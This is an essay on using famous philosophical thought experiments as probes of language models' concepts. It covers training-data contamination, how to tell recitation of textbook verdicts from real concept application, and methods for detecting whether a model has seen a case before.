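# Famous thought experiments in training data and the testing of language models' concepts

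## What is a language model being asked when it is given a philosophical case?

The method of cases tests claims about concepts. A philosopher proposes an account of a concept, for instance that knowledge is true belief held for good reasons. Someone else then describes a situation, often imaginary, and asks whether the concept applies. If people who have the concept give a different answer from the one the account implies, that counts against the account. The practice is old. *The Method(s) of Cases* (Maynes 2021) includes among its examples Socrates' objection to Cephalus' definition of justice in the *Republic*. Over the past two decades or so, experimental philosophers have turned such cases into questionnaires. They give people without philosophical training a short story (a "vignette") and record their judgments. *Experimental Philosophy* (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen 2026), an entry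 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this practice.

Researchers now give language models the same kind of case, hoping to find out where a model draws the boundary of a concept. Language models are programs trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Philosophers have published their famous cases together with the accepted answers, and developers train models on this kind of text. A model may therefore repeat the accepted answer without drawing any boundary.

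### From the method of cases to the concept probe

Philosophers disagree about what the method of cases can establish. Some, as Sytsma and colleagues explain, would limit its conclusions to words and concepts, such as what people ordinarily mean by "knowledge", while others draw conclusions about knowledge itself. Either way, the argument usually depends on how reliable the respondent is. In Maynes's version, a respondent judges that p, the respondent is to some degree reliable about such matters, and so p is credible to that degree. People reason this way when they take an umbrella because of a weather forecast, without having looked at the data. Maynes calls this the reliabilist use of cases and distinguishes it from an "etiological" use, in which the response is evidence about the respondent. For example, somebody's judgment that it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge may be evidence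 about that person's psychology, even if we draw no conclusion about whether pushing is wrong.

Putting a case to a language model is best understood as the etiological use, in which the researcher wants to learn what in the description led to the answer. Since hardly anyone consults a model to settle what knowledge is, the answer's origin matters far more than it would if the researcher only wanted a correct answer. A copied weather forecast is still good if the original was, but a copied answer to a philosophical case is evidence only about the copying.

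A concept probe is a description of a case, given to a language model with a question about whether a certain term applies in it. The model's answer is the verdict. A careful probe describes the case without using the term being tested. To test "knows", the researcher describes what a woman saw, what she concluded from it and what was actually true, and only then asks whether she knows. For "person", the description might cover what a patient with severe brain damage can still do and remember. For "harm", it might cover what one party did and how the other fared afterwards. If the description already says that the woman "found out", or that the second party "suffered an injury", the researcher has classified the case and the model only has to repeat that classification using the tested term.

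The researcher hopes to see how the model would apply a term such as "harm" to situations that nobody has labelled for it. The question has some practical importance because most situations in which people have to decide whether something is a harm come without a label.

Experimental philosophers have developed controls for their human respondents. Sytsma and colleagues mention individual questionnaires instead of a show of hands, careful tallies, and a neutral party to hand out the forms so that a teacher's authority does not sway the class. None of these controls guards against a respondent who has already read the answer, which is a small risk with laypeople but the first concern with language models.

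### Four canonical cases

A canonical case is a thought experiment in the wording or setting in which it became famous, and its textbook verdict is the answer described as standard in the philosophical literature. Two of the best-known cases are about knowledge, and two are about what words refer to.

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argued against the view that a person knows that P if and only if P is true, the person believes that P, and the person is justified in believing it. He assumed that one can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over from a belief to whatever one deduces from it. In his first story, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has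 ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but Gettier takes it to be clear that it is not knowledge, and this is the standard textbook verdict.

The second story has the same structure. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, a city he picked at random. Jones's car turns out to be a rental, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Philosophers now use "Gettier case" for any case in which someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck.

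The fake barn case comes from Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976), which gives two versions of the story. In the first, Henry drives through the countryside with his son and names what they pass, including a cow, a tractor and a barn. He has excellent eyesight and a clear view, and the barn is real. Goldman thinks most of us would readily say that Henry knows it is a barn. The second version adds that the district is full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry has not come across one yet and is looking at a real barn, but he would have mistaken a façade for one. Goldman thinks we would then be strongly inclined to withdraw the claim that Henry knows.

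The textbook verdict on the second telling is that Henry does not know, although *On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) points out that many people may judge that he does. The case interested Goldman because Henry's belief, his evidence and the causal route from the barn to the belief are the same in both tellings, and only the neighbourhood differs. He explained the verdict by proposing that knowing requires being able to tell the actual situation apart from the relevant alternatives, and that the façades make "it is a façade" relevant. He left open how near the façades must be, and asked whether it would matter if the only ones were in Sweden.

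Putnam (1975) presents the Twin Earth case in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. He imagines a planet almost exactly like ours, including its English speakers, except that the liquid that fills its lakes, falls as rain and quenches thirst has a long chemical formula, which he abbreviates as XYZ. At ordinary temperatures and pressures, nobody could tell it from our water. He then considers two speakers in 1750, one on each planet, when neither planet had the chemistry to discover the difference. The two may be alike in every thought and feeling. Putnam holds that "water" nonetheless applied to H2O when the speaker on Earth used it and to XYZ when the speaker on Twin Earth did, so what is in a speaker's head does not determine what the speaker's word applies to.

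This story contains two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the liquid on the distant planet is water if the lakes there hold XYZ while ours hold H2O, as they actually do. The textbook answer is that it isn't water as we use the word, though the inhabitants' own word "water" does apply to it. The second is whether "water" would apply to the liquid in our own lakes and taps if there were no distant planet in the story and chemists discovered that this liquid had been XYZ all along.

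Putnam does not raise this second question when he tells the story, but his account of the word "water" gives an answer. On that account, something is water if it is the same liquid as the samples we point to, provided that those samples are the same liquid as most of what speakers around us have called "water". If all of that was XYZ, then XYZ is water, and we were mistaken about its chemistry. Whether XYZ is water therefore depends on whether it is the liquid in our own lakes or only in someone else's. Descriptions of the two cases share nearly all their vocabulary, even though the correct answers are opposite.

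The last case is about proper names. In *Naming and Necessity*, based on lectures he gave in January 1970, Saul Kripke argues against the theory that a name refers to whatever uniquely fits most of the descriptions a speaker associates with it. Many people associate the name "Gödel" only with proving the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt did the work, and that his friend Gödel obtained the manuscript and got the credit. If the theory were right, these people would be talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". In *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) quote Kripke's verdict, "We simply are not," and add that almost all philosophers agree with him, including most of his opponents.

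Machery and colleagues also turned the story into a questionnaire item. In their version, a student called John has heard nothing about Gödel except that he discovered the theorem. Participants must say whether John, when he uses the name, is talking about the person who really made the discovery or the person who took the manuscript and claimed the credit. The question avoids the technical word "refer" and could be given to a model unchanged as a concept probe.

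The trolley and footbridge dilemmas are a famous pair of cases in moral philosophy. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The usual verdict is that diverting the trolley is permissible but pushing the man is wrong.

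The original wordings of these cases make poor probes because they give away part of the answer, even to a model that has never seen them. Putnam asks his reader to suppose that the seas and lakes of Twin Earth "contain XYZ and not water", which already states that XYZ is not water. The Gödel story supposes that Gödel did not write the proof, and so already uses his name for the man who took the manuscript. The vignette about John does the same. Gettier states his verdict in the same paragraph that reveals whose coins they were. None of this is a fault in a philosophical paper, where the author is arguing for a conclusion, but it is a problem when a researcher pastes the passage into a prompt.

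### How a model can learn a verdict from text

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. The model is a network of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed it passages from an enormous collection of text, and it assigns probabilities to the next word or word fragment. After each batch, the training procedure shifts the numbers slightly to make the continuations that occurred in the text more probable. Nobody marks which sentences are true or which are philosophy, and the model tends to learn whatever regularities help with prediction.

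Suppose the collection contains many tellings of the story about the coins. Most of them say that Smith does not know, shortly before or after mentioning the ten coins in his pocket. Such tellings are easy to find outside the journals. Futility Closet's *The Gettier Problem* (2011) reprints the original passage, including the verdict, for general readers. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Gettier Problem and the Definition of Knowledge* (2014), a teaching text, says before the story starts that the belief in it will not look like knowledge. A New Statesman piece retells another case, Twin Earth, with a duplicate reader holding a duplicate magazine. A given model may not have trained on these pages, but they illustrate how close together a case and its verdict tend to appear. A model trained on enough such text could assign a high probability to "Smith does not know" from the names and the coins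 alone.

Next, in post-training, developers train the network to answer questions and follow instructions, typically with example answers and ratings of the answers it produces. The network can also learn a verdict at this stage. If the people who write the examples or rate the answers have the textbook in mind, the procedure rewards the textbook verdict.

The same two stages could also teach a model to use the word "knows" properly. The training text contains a vast number of ordinary sentences about people who find things out, guess, or are fooled, and a model that predicts such sentences well may have learned a good deal about the difference between knowing something and being right by luck. So we can't tell which of the two a model learned just from the fact that it learned from text.

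### Contamination, recitation and concept application

Training data is contaminated when it contains a test case, its verdict or discussion of it. Recitation and concept application are ways a model can reach an answer. A model recites when it recognises a case and gives the verdict associated with it, whatever the details of the version it has been given. It applies the concept when its verdict depends on the features of the described case that matter to the concept. Contamination makes recitation possible, but the model may still apply the concept, just as a student who has read Gettier can still judge a new story on its merits.

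Four features of the coin story matter to whether Smith knows: his belief is true, his evidence is good, his reasoning relies on a falsehood (that Jones will get the job), and the contents of his own pocket, which his evidence did not concern, make the belief true. The names and the number of coins do not matter. Two models might both give the textbook answer, that Smith does not know. If the story is then changed only so that the president was right and Jones gets the job, with the ten coins that Smith counted still in his pocket, Smith's belief is true for the reason he holds it, and Gettier's problem no longer arises.

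The original wording could not distinguish a model that applies the concept of knowledge from one that recites the standard answer. With the changed wording, a model that applies the concept should say that Smith knows, or base any remaining doubts on something else in the story, such as whether anyone can know a hiring decision in advance. A model that recites will still deny that Smith knows, because the story still contains Smith, Jones, the president and the ten coins.

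Some answers fall in between. A model might have learned from epistemology textbooks the general rule that a belief is not knowledge if it rests on a falsehood and is true by luck, and might apply that rule to each new story. This is concept application by the definition above, since the verdict follows the right features, although the concept may be one that philosophers use and most speakers don't.

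Kneer and colleagues quote a stricter requirement from the philosopher Kirk Ludwig, who wants the subject of a thought experiment to be able to identify judgments that rest solely on competence with the concept. They doubt that philosophers' own judgments about cases are typically of this kind. It would be odd to hold models to a standard that philosophers may not meet, and the definition of concept application does not do so. It concerns what the verdict depends on, regardless of how the model acquired the concept.

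## Why does the textbook verdict on a famous case tell so little about a model's concept?

Suppose a model reads Gettier's story about the ten coins and gives the textbook answer, that Smith's true belief is not knowledge. This is only weak evidence that the model has the concept of knowledge, because it may be repeating an answer from its training data.

A model's training data very probably contain the famous story together with its textbook verdict. A model that only recites would give this verdict as soon as it recognised the story, and a model that applies the concept would usually give it too, because competent users of the word agree with the textbook on most canonical cases. An answer supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first than under the second. Both explanations make the textbook verdict very likely, so it hardly helps to choose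 between them.

Researchers can rarely search a model's training data, so the premise about the data is usually an assumption. It is safe for a story that general-interest websites reprint in full, but less so for a case from a single journal article. The premise about competent users has exceptions in divergence cases, where the textbook verdict differs from that of most ordinary speakers. A model that had learned "knows" from everyday talk would probably disagree with the textbook on such a case. The fake barn case seems to be one, so a model's denial that Henry knows is, if anything, evidence against its having the everyday concept.

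### The argument in numbers

Some invented numbers make the size of the problem clearer. Say the researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that the model applies the concept and that it recites. A model that applies the concept has a 0.90 chance of giving the textbook verdict. It falls short of certainty because it may misread the story, or have a slightly different concept from the textbook's. A model that recites has a 0.98 chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model applies the concept, given that it has produced the textbook verdict, is

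(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.48.

The researcher began at 0.50, so the correct answer has taught them almost nothing, and the small change is in the wrong direction. Adding more famous cases does not help. If the model gives the textbook verdict on ten canonical cases, with the same chances each time, the probability falls to about 0.30. (This assumes that the ten answers are independent once we know which sort of model it is. They probably aren't, so the real drop would be smaller.)

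A flipped variant is a canonical case with a small edit that makes its known answer wrong, such as the coin story in which Jones gets the job. A model that applies the concept still has a 0.90 chance of answering correctly. For a model that recites, the assumed chance is 0.20, since it will sometimes notice the edit or guess correctly. If both kinds of model are equally likely at the start, a correct answer raises the probability that the model applies the concept to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.20), or about 0.82, and a wrong answer lowers it to about 0.11. These results depend mostly on the 0.20, and only experiments can establish the true figure for a real model.

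The same arithmetic explains why experimental philosophers' questionnaires work reasonably well on people. A layperson who has never read Gettier can't recite the textbook verdict from memory. If someone who doesn't apply the concept guesses instead, with a 0.50 chance of giving the textbook verdict, then that verdict raises the probability that the person applied the concept from 0.50 to 0.64.

A model may also be guessing, and the textbook verdict is some evidence against that. Suppose that a model is equally likely to be applying the concept, reciting the verdict or guessing. The textbook verdict on one canonical case then lowers the probability of guessing from 0.33 to 0.21, while a different answer would raise it to 0.81. A famous case can therefore screen out models that cannot follow the story at all.

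"Applies" and "recites" describe how a model reaches its answer to a particular story, so the same model may recite on the coins but still apply the concept to a new story. A wrong answer on the flipped coin story is strong evidence that the model recited on that story, but weaker evidence that it lacks the concept.

### Wording, verdict, theory and genre

Different tests detect different things a model may have learned about a case. It may have learned only the wording, for instance from an appendix that lists questionnaire items without results. A completion test is designed to detect this. The researcher gives the model the opening of the text and checks whether it continues nearly word for word. Knowing only the wording does little harm, because the model hasn't learned a verdict along with it.

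Memorization is harder to detect when the model has learned the verdict without the wording. Lecture notes and summaries can teach a model to associate Smith, Jones and the coins with "does not know", even if it could not reproduce a line of Gettier's paper. A completion test won't detect this, and neither will a paraphrase that keeps the names. A flipped variant can detect it, and so can a disguised case, which keeps the structure of the original but removes the cues the model associates with the verdict by changing the names, setting and wording.

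A model may also have learned the theory that explains the verdict, such as the textbook rule about falsehood and luck. It would then do well on flipped variants and disguised cases, and equally well on novel variants, which are new stories with the same structure. To find out whether the model is applying the epistemologists' concept or the everyday one, a researcher needs a divergence case, where the two concepts give different verdicts. In the case of Henry among the façades, a model that had learned Goldman's theory of relevant alternatives would answer that he doesn't know, while a model that had learned the word "know" from everyday talk would be more likely to answer that he does.

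Knowledge of a whole genre is the hardest thing to test for. Philosophers have been publishing variants of each other's cases for decades, along with their verdicts. Goldman, for example, told the barn story first without the façades, where Henry knows he is seeing a barn, and then with them, where he doesn't. A researcher who removes the façades and takes "Henry knows" as a sign of understanding is repeating Goldman's first version, and a model could recite that verdict as easily as the other.

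Suppose exposure to published variants raises the reciting model's chance of getting a flipped variant right from 0.20 to 0.60. A correct answer then raises the probability that a model is applying the concept from 0.50 to only 0.60. The tester then needs a combination of features that nobody has published, or a vintage model, trained only on text from before the genre existed.

### Blockhead

At the extreme, a system would have been given every possible variant along with a sensible answer to each. Block described such a machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A large team of programmers lists every conversation that a person could type in an hour and in which at least one party talks sense. The list is enormous but finite. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and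 prints its next sentence. After each reply, the machine searches again for conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far. To keep the answers consistent, the programmers might base them all on what one person, Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

Block's machine would converse sensibly for an hour on any subject, but he credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man called Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

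Blockhead is the extreme case of recitation. It has a stored answer for every case, including every flipped variant, and because the programmers judged each case on its merits, the answers change with the relevant features as they should. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process behind it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, disputes this and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself shows its lack of intelligence. Either way, a researcher who has only a model's verdicts could not tell a complete Blockhead from a model that applies the concept.

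No developer could build such a machine, because the list would be impossibly long. Block considers this objection. On his admittedly arbitrary figures, there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation might contain a hundred of them, which makes 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, but the length of the list matters a great deal to someone testing real models.

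A short vignette with twenty details, each of which could be filled in ten ways, has 10^20 versions. According to Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Meta's largest Llama 2 model was trained on 2 trillion (2 × 10^12) tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even a collection a million times larger could hold only a tiny fraction of the versions, so a model that answers freshly combined cases correctly is not looking them up whole. It may still be matching on a few familiar details and ignoring the rest, so a tester has to change details that matter to the concept.

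Millière and Buckner propose treating Blockhead-style lookup as the null hypothesis about language models and asking what evidence refutes it. The hypothesis is worth taking seriously because neural networks can memorise on a large scale. In experiments they cite, networks learned randomly assigned labels for millions of items, which they could only do by memorising, since there was no principle to discover. A model that draws on such a store is like a student who has found the answer key online. They think language models are more than Blockheads, because the models can blend patterns from their training into new output. But a model that can do this may still retrieve a stored answer when someone shows it one of the most frequently discussed stories in philosophy.

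### Philosophers as contaminated judges

Philosophers worried that theory contaminates intuitions before anyone tested language models on these cases. In *Philosophical Theory and Intuitional Evidence* (1998), Alvin Goldman, who introduced the barn case, and Joel Pust argue that a person's intuition about a case is evidence about that person's own concept, which they treat as a psychological structure. A concept probe uses a model's answers in much the same way. But a philosopher committed to a theory may see the case as the theory requires, and the intuition then reflects the theory instead of the concept. Goldman and Pust therefore prefer the intuitions of ordinary inquirers. *The Role of Theory Contamination in Intuitions* (1999) replies that theory contaminates everyone's intuitions, and appeals to those of experts instead.

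Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, was more pessimistic. When Galileo's opponents asked whether the mountains on the moon were artefacts of his telescope, the proper response was to point the telescope at something of known size and shape. Cummins saw no equivalent check for philosophical intuitions. It would require independent access to the facts about knowledge or justice, presumably through a finished theory, and anyone with such a theory would no longer need the intuitions. He thought intuitions most probably come from tacit theories, and that these theories are probably inaccurate. Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, objects that eyesight would fail the same standard, because an eye specialist who checks a patient's vision with a chart relies on their own eyes to do so.

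A language model is in one respect easier to calibrate than a philosopher, because researchers can use test items on which everyone already agrees. Cummins excludes these items because asking about them would be pointless, but they are useful with a model. Nobody disputes that a woman who reads the time off a working clock knows what time it is, but researchers can't assume that a given model will give that answer. They also can't assume that it will give the agreed answer after they change a detail that changes what that answer is.

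More optimistic philosophers defend their practice by saying that training makes them better judges of cases. If this "expertise defence" is right, a model's extensive exposure to philosophy might count in its favour. Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot (2022), in *Philosophers' linguistic expertise*, distinguish several skills that philosophers might have acquired. Philosophers might have more practice with the method of cases, know more about the subject, or be better at using context to work out what a description means, for example by ignoring the rotting flesh when a philosopher speaks of zombies.

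In their review, Fischer and colleagues count eight studies that compared philosophers with laypeople on ethically relevant cases and checked how stable the judgments were. Irrelevant factors influenced the philosophers in all eight. For instance, the order of presentation swayed expert ethicists' judgments about trolley cases as much as laypeople's. In another study, philosophers were significantly closer than laypeople to the textbook consensus on only three of six cases from theoretical philosophy. Closeness to the consensus is also a doubtful measure of skill, since a philosopher can match the consensus by remembering it.

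Fischer and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which academic philosophers and psychology undergraduates rated the plausibility of single sentences. The philosophers seemed better at using concepts, but they were about as prone as the students to a bias in which a word's most prominent sense influences how people read a sentence that uses the word in another sense.

None of these comparisons shows how philosophers come to differ from other people, so researchers at the University of Warsaw followed students through their degrees. They recruited 226 undergraduates who started in 2017 or 2018, some studying philosophy and the others, as a comparison group, studying cognitive science. The students judged the same ten cases up to seven times, at the start of each of six semesters and once more after the programme ended. For each case, they chose an answer and rated their confidence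 in it, and the researchers combined the two into a score between −5 and +5. The cases included a Gettier case, the fake barns, Twin Earth, the Gödel story and Truetemp, in which a man has accurate beliefs about the temperature because of a device in his head that he doesn't know about.

At the first test, most students in both groups said that the person in the Gettier case lacks knowledge, but tended to say that the driver among the fake barns does know. The philosophy students then took an epistemology course in their first semester that discussed both cases at length. By the second test, their scores on the Gettier case had moved about 2.3 points towards the textbook verdict, relative to the comparison group of cognitive science students. From the second test on, the philosophy students also tended to deny that the driver knows, while the cognitive science students continued to say that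 he does.

As far as the researchers knew, the epistemology course did not cover Truetemp. The philosophy students' scores on that case changed very little, and the researchers could not attribute the small change to a correction towards the textbook. They reasoned that a general skill at judging cases would have affected all ten, and a skill specific to epistemology would have affected Truetemp along with the other two. They concluded that most of the changes probably occurred because students adopted the verdicts their teachers endorsed. Selection did not seem to explain the pattern, since students who initially disagreed with the textbook were no more likely to drop out.

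These results call for caution because the study covered only one university, the comparison group also took some philosophy, and the changes did not always match the timetable. Scores on the Gödel story changed before the relevant classes, possibly because a logic course had mentioned it. On Twin Earth, most students already agreed with the textbook, and teaching did not make them surer.

A bigger limitation for the present question is that the questionnaire contained no flipped variants, so a student who had understood why a lucky true belief falls short of knowledge would get the same score as one who had memorised the answer. Truetemp is also not an ideal test of transfer, because it concerns whether a reliable belief also needs reasons behind it to count as knowledge, and a student can learn Gettier's lesson about luck without learning anything new about that. Still, the students' verdicts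 changed mostly on the cases they had discussed, which is also what one would expect of a model that recites memorised verdicts.

### What a word refers to and how a model will apply it

A researcher might want to find out what a word refers to, or to predict how a particular model will apply it to a new case. Knowing what the word refers to may not be enough to make that prediction. Putnam admits that he cannot tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still refers to elms, because he relies on other speakers who can tell the trees apart, but he could not reliably pick out the elms in a wood.

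Most people who wear gold rings cannot test gold and don't need to, because specialists can. When the wearers say "gold", they refer to the metal that those specialists would identify. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour. It suggests an objection to the argument about recitation. If reference depends partly on deference to experts, then when a model repeats what epistemologists say about knowledge, its word "knowledge" may well refer to knowledge, and its reliance on them would be no more of a defect than a customer's reliance on a jeweller.

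"Know" probably doesn't work like "gold". Putnam says that some words, such as "chair", involve no division of linguistic labour, and people generally distinguish knowing from guessing without consulting anybody. The studies of philosophers' judgments give little reason to treat philosophers as the experts on "know". It is also unclear whether a model takes part in the cooperation between speakers and experts that Putnam describes.

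Even if the objection succeeds completely, it establishes only what the model's word refers to. The model's next verdict is still as uncertain as Putnam's next attempt to pick out an elm. A model might correctly repeat that XYZ on a distant planet is not water, then give the same verdict about XYZ in our own lakes, where Putnam's account implies that it is water. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's use of "harm" in a situation that nobody has labelled needs to know how the model will apply the word there.

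Another objection is that people also learn concepts from examples that others have already labeled, so it would be unfair to disqualify a model for doing the same. A parent tells a child that one statement was a lie and another was only a mistake, and law students learn what negligence is from decided cases. The objection is right about learning, and a model could acquire a good concept of knowledge from Gettier's paper and its successors. Block makes a similar concession about machines in general. He expects that if people ever build an intelligent machine, they will do it by giving it ways to learn and solve problems, and its intelligence will then be its own.

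However, a parent who wants to check whether the child has understood will not ask about the same lie again, because the child would probably get it right either way. The objection gives a reason to think that a model may have learned the concept, but the even odds in the calculation already allowed for that. A model that recites is still just as likely to give the textbook answer to the familiar case.

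Finally, immersion in philosophical discussion might make a model a better judge. Sękowski (2022), in *Concept Revision, Concept Application and the Role of Intuitions in Gettier Cases*, defends a limited version of this idea for people, using a football match to distinguish two kinds of argument. Two spectators who disagree about whether a goal has been scored both accept the rule that the whole ball must cross the line, but argue about where the ball was. Sękowski calls these concept-application arguments. Members of FIFA, football's governing body, might agree about where the ball was but argue about whether to change the rule, and Sękowski calls these concept-revision arguments.

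People can argue about whether Smith's belief meets the accepted conditions for knowledge, or about which conditions to accept. Sękowski holds that the intuitions of people immersed in philosophical discussion can be reliable evidence about which conditions to accept, because they express what participants in that discussion expect of the concept. He considers them poor evidence about whether an accepted concept applies. He has in mind intuitions about the conditions themselves, for example that nobody knows what they merely got right by luck, rather than verdicts on cases.

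A researcher uses a concept probe to find out how a model will judge new cases. If the comparison with people holds, a model that has absorbed decades of epistemology might be worth consulting about how to define knowledge, and some would even treat models' verdicts on cases as better than human ones. But that reading makes it harder to find out how the model will judge a new case, because the more published variants it has read, the more often it can recite the right verdict, even for a variant altered to reverse the original one.

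## How can one establish, or rule out, that a model has met a case before?

Most companies do not publish their training data, so testers who worry about recitation usually look for traces of a case in what the model writes. A clear trace establishes that the model has met the case. Ruling this out is much harder, because most methods look for the original wording, and a model can learn a verdict from text that shares little of it.

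### Completing the passage and naming its source

The completion test works best on a passage with arbitrary details, such as Gettier's second story, in which Smith picks Boston, Barcelona and Brest-Litovsk at random. A researcher can give a model the passage up to and including "Boston" and let it continue, taking the most probable word at each step. Hardly anyone could guess Brest-Litovsk from the story, so a model that supplies the other two cities in the right order was almost certainly trained on the text. Agreement on more predictable words is weaker evidence. To estimate how much agreement to expect by chance, the researcher can run the same test on a newly written story of similar style and length.

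A researcher can conclude much less from a failed test. The model may have memorised the passage and still not reproduce it, either because its developers trained it to summarise published text instead of copying it, or because the opening was too short to identify the passage. The test is more informative when run on the "base model", the network as it stood after pretraining, which some developers also release.

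A researcher can also describe the case and ask the model where it comes from. This may detect exposure that a completion test misses, since a model that learned the coin story from lecture notes may still name Gettier. But the model may also attribute a newly written story to Gettier because he is known for stories of that kind, so the researcher has to ask about some new stories too. If the model attributes those to Gettier, its answer about the original case shows only that it recognises the genre. The researcher can learn more by asking for details that the description left out, such as the city where Brown turned out to be.

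A model that names no source may still have been trained on the case. It may have learned to connect the coins with "does not know" from pages that never mention Gettier. Models' statements about their training are also a poor guide to what it included. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes the computer scientist David Duvenaud, who with two colleagues trained a model called talkie only on text from before 1931. As far as they could tell, their models could not introspect well enough to work out when their training data ended.

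Researchers should ask a model where a case comes from after it has given its verdict, or better, in a separate conversation, because a model that has just written "Gettier" may be more inclined to give the textbook answer. They can use the same question to check whether a model recognises a disguised case.

### Searching the training data

A few developers publish their training data, so a researcher can search it for the case directly. One is the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for searching everything these models were trained on. The training data for the largest OLMo model at the time contained 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

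The tool relies on a search engine called infini-gram, which sorts every position in the collection alphabetically by the text that follows it. All the places where "ten coins in his pocket" occurs are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program can find them in a few steps without reading through the collection. A researcher can search for a distinctive phrase from a case, count how often it occurs and read the documents around it, including whatever they say about the verdict.

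OLMoTrace works in the other direction, from a model's answer back to the data. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the ones made up of the least common words, and fetches up to ten documents for each, all in about four and a half seconds on average. If a model explained its verdict on Henry and the barns with an unusual phrase from someone's lecture notes, OLMoTrace might well find the notes. It would not help if the answer were only "Henry does not know", because those words are too common to identify a particular document. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer. Finding the lecture notes would establish that the data contained them, but the model might have given the same verdict without them.

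Searching the training data can settle whether a text was in it, which questioning the model cannot do with certainty. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a more compact version of the infini-gram search engine, compared 24 widely used benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with three large text collections and found non-trivial overlap for 12 of the benchmarks.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because these tools only match exact strings. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on very short snippets, but on snippets of more than 15 tokens it scored roughly 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. Each changed name interrupted the match and left only short fragments, which many documents shared.

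A search for the original wording of the coin story could miss a retelling that replaces Smith and Jones with Garcia and Lee, and it would miss a Polish translation. A careful researcher would search for several short fragments, in several languages, and for combinations such as "justified true belief" near "coins". That search could still miss a retelling with the same structure but different details, such as one about a raffle and a striped scarf.

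### Statistical tests of membership

For models with unpublished data, researchers have tried to infer from a model's probabilities whether a particular text was in its training set. They call this membership inference. Training makes the texts in the data more probable to the model, so a text that it finds unusually predictable may have been among them. The simplest score is the average surprise per token,

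−(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all the tokens before it),

where n is the number of tokens in the text. A low score suggests that the model has seen the text, but it may also just mean that the text is ordinary. "The cat sat on the mat" would score low in any case.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several such tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters. The models were trained on a public collection, so the researchers knew which texts the models had seen. In most settings the tests barely did better than guessing. The researchers attribute this to developers training on an enormous amount of text and going through it only a few times, and to the fuzzy line between seen and unseen text.

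Famous thought experiments probably make the first problem less serious, since a story that thousands of pages repeat should leave a stronger trace than a page the model saw once. But they make the second problem worse. A new retelling of the coin story shares so many phrases with old ones that a model would predict its text well even if nobody had ever published that retelling.

More powerful tests use reference models. The researcher trains many additional models, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group the tested model resembles more. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) scaled one of the strongest of these tests to models with a billion parameters. The test worked, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. AUC is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen text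 from the training data as more likely to have been in it than a randomly chosen text from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is also impractical to train dozens of models the size of a commercial one to check a single vignette.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, are more optimistic, but only about large quantities of text. They argue that the tests work when researchers pool evidence from many documents, and that earlier apparent successes usually came from badly designed comparisons that contained a shortcut. For example, if all the seen texts are old and all the unseen ones are new, a test can succeed by detecting the date. Comparing Gettier's 1963 passage with a story written this year has the same problem.

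A paraphrase of the original is a better comparison, though the tested model should not write it. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026), which tried detection methods on six models, used a seventh to write the paraphrases, because a model may be more likely to recognise text that it generated itself. Pooling could also help with a published questionnaire, where the researcher can test forty vignettes together to see whether the whole appendix was in the data, but a single story of a hundred words provides very little to pool.

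### Learning the verdict from other people's words

If developers deleted every copy of Gettier's paper from their training data, the lecture notes and retellings that report his verdict would remain. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks in general. Paraphrases, fragments of solutions and records of discussions can still lead a model to the right answer after developers remove exact copies of the questions.

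Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how common such material is in the training data of Olmo 3. They searched all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for what they call semantic duplicates. These are training texts that differ from a test question in wording but have the same underlying structure, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. A program first picked out the training texts closest in meaning to each test question, and another language model then judged which were real duplicates.

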